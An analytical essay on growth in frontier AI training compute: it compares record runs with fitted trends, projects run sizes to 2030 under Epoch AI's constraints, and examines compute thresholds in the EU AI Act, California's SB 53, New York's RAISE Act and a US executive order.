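Growth in compute is easiest to mistake for growth in capability when several growth rates have already been multiplied together. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from growth in training compute of 4.5x a year. They multiply this by 3x for better training algorithms and by another 3x for post-training, a figure they attribute to an informal estimate by Anthropic. They conclude that, for the capabilities of the best models, it is as if compute were growing more than 30x a year. This figure describes equivalent compute, but a hurried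 reader could easily take it to mean that models become 30 times better each year.

The result is also less certain than it looks. If we use Epoch AI's wide interval for 2022 to 2024, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, and leave the other two factors unchanged, the product ranges from about 14x to 106x.

The largest known run doesn't necessarily produce the best model at everything. Lee breaks the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

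### Forecasts to 2030

Small differences compound quickly in compute projections. In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that if training compute keeps growing 5x a year until 2030, the most compute-intensive models could use roughly 3,000 times more than in early 2026. The summary box at the start of the same chapter gives a 125-fold increase by the same year. Growth of 5x a year gives a 3,125-fold increase over five years and a 125-fold increase over three, so the two figures probably cover different numbers of years.

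Neither figure comes with a starting run, and the choice of run matters just as much. Grok 4 was the largest known training run when the report came out, at 5.0×10^26 FLOP. Multiplying that by 3,000 gives 1.5×10^30 FLOP. Starting from GPT-5, estimated at 6.6×10^25 FLOP, gives about 2×10^29.

That lower number happens to match the main result of a 2024 Epoch AI study on whether growth of 4x a year could continue to 2030. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

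| Constraint | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | hardware much like that of 2024 | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

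The last row reflects the time a chip cluster needs to pass data forward and back through a model. Larger models need more of these passes in sequence, and beyond some point, adding chips doesn't shorten the sequence.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

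By the same calculation, 3,000-fold growth looks much harder to achieve. A run of 1.5×10^30 FLOP would need about 45 gigawatts, which is the very top of Epoch AI's range for a network of US sites and more than the roughly 40 gigawatts of capacity that all US data centers had in 2024. Bengio and colleagues say that growth "at current rates" is feasible until around 2030, but Epoch AI tested growth of 4x a year, and five years at 5x gives three times as much compute as five years at 4x.

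The next table projects the largest run at the end of 2030 from four possible starting points.

| Starting run | At 3x a year | At 4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.1×10^29 | 1.0×10^30 | 5.9×10^30 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 2.1×10^29 | 1.0×10^30 | 3.4×10^30 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.5×10^28 | 1.2×10^29 | 3.9×10^29 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 1.1×10^29 | 3.8×10^29 | 1.0×10^30 |

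Raising the assumed growth rate from 3x to 5x a year increases the projection about ninefold if it starts from Astra and more than fiftyfold if it starts from GPT-4. A recent starting point leaves less time for an error in the rate to compound, but the forecast then also depends on whether that one run was large or small for its date. This is why projections from GPT-5 and Grok 4, released a month apart, differ about eightfold. Astra is the best starting point of the four because it is the most recent and the largest. Reaching 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 from Astra would take growth of 3.4x a year.

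Epoch AI's study is about what is physically possible, and it says the outcome depends on whether developers will invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Power may be less of a constraint than Epoch AI expected. In 2024 it guessed that the best-supplied US company might control a third of about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030. In a later article, it reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

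Spending is harder to extrapolate. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a current frontier run costs about $500 million, and Epoch AI finds that training costs are growing 3.5x a year. At that pace, one run would cost about $260 billion in five years. Some company might pay that, but it would need far stronger evidence of a return than any developer has needed so far. For this reason alone, 3x to 4x a year is a more sensible central assumption for 2030 than 5x.

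A forecast of capability also has to include algorithmic efficiency, which is more uncertain than compute growth. Bengio and colleagues put efficiency gains at 2x to 6x a year. Over five years, those rates compound to between 32-fold and almost 8,000-fold, so the high estimate is about 240 times the low one. For compute, the gap between 3x and 5x annual growth is only a factor of 13 over the same period.

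### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

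Only GPT-4 was known to have passed this level in March 2023, but Epoch AI's list has about 20 such models by the end of 2024. The largest training run barely grew over that period, so anyone who used it to judge how many models the Act would cover would have missed almost all of this increase, which came from other developers catching up.

For such questions an analyst needs a count of models, which the trend line alone can't supply. Epoch AI projects its counts from investment in the largest run, the total number of models released each year and the number that come close to the largest in training compute. It counts only notable models, and warns that for thresholds far below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the true number could easily be four times higher. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

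A threshold above the record has the opposite problem. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times GPT-4's compute. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later xAI released Grok 3, the first model known to have exceeded the threshold. The order also applied to models in development, so it may have affected Grok 3 before its release. But no model released before the order was revoked is known to have met the threshold.

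Two states have since adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold from 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on large developers. The largest training run now exceeds the threshold. Public estimates put Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra above it, although the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative.

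The number of covered models should now grow as others catch up, as it did in Europe, though perhaps not to the 30 or so that Epoch AI expected by the start of 2027. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, and *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this count includes post-training compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too, while several earlier Opus models probably used less.

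backslashN sees a larger problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal would let developers publish better algorithms freely, on the reasoning that inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. That works only while dangerous models need very large clusters. At 40% utilisation, about 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months, and 3,200 could complete one of 10^25. The largest known data center has the power of 1.5 million.

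Efficient models can also stay below a threshold. DeepSeek-R1, which matched Grok 3's capability score, was trained with about 4×10^24 FLOP, less than even the European threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a developer in December 2026 could match a March 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only about 1.6×10^23 FLOP.

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models while missing some efficient ones. Raising it in line with the trend would solve only the first problem. Limits based on pretraining loss would account for some efficiency gains but miss improvements from reinforcement learning.

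The training compute counted under a law can also differ from the figure in a public database. The AI Act's recitals include computation used to generate synthetic data, which the usual estimates for language models leave out. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. For a model close to a threshold, these rules could affect whether the law applies.

### The position in December 2026

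In December 2026, the record and the trend again show different growth rates. Astra used about 1.9 times the compute of Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier, so the record grew 1.7x a year between them. From GPT-4 to Astra, over 42 months, it grew about 45-fold, or 3.0x a year. Epoch AI's fitted trend for the five largest language models is still 5x a year.

If the largest training run had grown 4x to 5x a year since GPT-4's release, it would have reached 2.7×10^27 to 5.9×10^27 FLOP by September 2026, when Astra came out. By December it would have reached 3.8×10^27 to 8.8×10^27 FLOP, four to nine times Astra's estimated compute. This gap could mean that growth has slowed, that the next large run has not arrived yet, or that the list of known runs is incomplete.

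The comparison with Grok 4 is weak evidence about which is right, because it starts just after a jump and 1.9x is well within the margin of error for two outside estimates. The longer comparison, with GPT-4, is more useful. If the figure for Astra is wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, growth since GPT-4 was between 2.2x and 4.1x a year. An error that large could be just enough to reconcile the record with growth of 4x a year, but not 5x.

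An undisclosed larger run would also raise the growth rate. If Claude Mythos used 1.3×10^27 FLOP, as one guess has it, growth since GPT-4 would be 3.6x to 3.8x a year, depending on which release in the spring or summer of 2026 the guess refers to. Anthropic's statement makes this guess less likely, though it remains possible under Nesov's reading. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower pretraining loss than Astra's, and it could have used more compute. Returning to the 4x line in December would take a run four times as large as Astra's, and no source suggests that anyone has finished one.

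Such a run is physically possible. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the site with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, could perform about 4.7×10^27 operations in three months at 40% utilisation, which is within the predicted range. So if the shortfall is real, it comes from how companies have divided their compute or how recently the largest sites opened, rather than from a lack of hardware.

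This is consistent with an ordinary wait between steps. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so long waits are normal if the largest runs need new sites. The largest run looked about as far below the trend at the end of 2024, and Grok 3 closed most of that shortfall within weeks. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that 400,000 GPUs would come online after the roughly 100,000 that trained Astra. If OpenAI used all 400,000 for one run of the same length, and the chips were similar, the run would take about 3.8×10^27 FLOP.

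But even that might not restore the old rate. If the model came out in September 2027, a year after Astra, the record would have grown 4x in that year but would have averaged only 3.2x a year since GPT-4. By then, a line starting from GPT-4 would reach 2.9×10^27 FLOP at 3x a year, 1.1×10^28 at 4x and 2.9×10^28 at 5x.

OpenAI's expansion plans also suggest slower growth. Epoch AI calculates that if the company has 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown about 2.5x a year since 2025, down from 3x a year before. If its chips become more energy-efficient at the long-run average of 1.28x a year, its total computing power will grow about 3.2x a year. For training runs to grow 5x a year, they would have to use a larger share of OpenAI's chips each year or last longer, and neither can continue for long.

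The fitted trend of 5x a year is only weak evidence against a slowdown, because long fits are slow to reflect changes in growth. The most likely explanation is therefore that underlying growth in the largest runs has slowed to between 3x and 4x a year and the next clear jump has not happened yet. Missing runs may account for part of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. Under the test described earlier, the record alone could not rule out growth of 4–5x a year until about November 2027. A run above 10^28 FLOP before then would be good evidence that the old rate has continued.

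### Which measure to use

| Question | Best measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone trained a model above a given level? | Record run | Larger runs may be undisclosed |
| How quickly are leading developers scaling up? | Fitted trend, with its interval | It responds slowly to a change |
| Has growth slowed recently? | Record and trend together, plus the compute of the next-largest models | A gap of two years can be normal |
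| How large could a run be in 2030? | Growth of 3x to 5x a year from a recent record | What is feasible may not be affordable |
| How many models will a law cover? | A count of models near and above the threshold | Legal counting rules differ from those of databases |
| Is one company's pretraining improving? | Pretraining loss on the same test text | Figures from different companies are not comparable |
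| Which model is most capable? | Benchmark index or time horizon | Results vary by subject |
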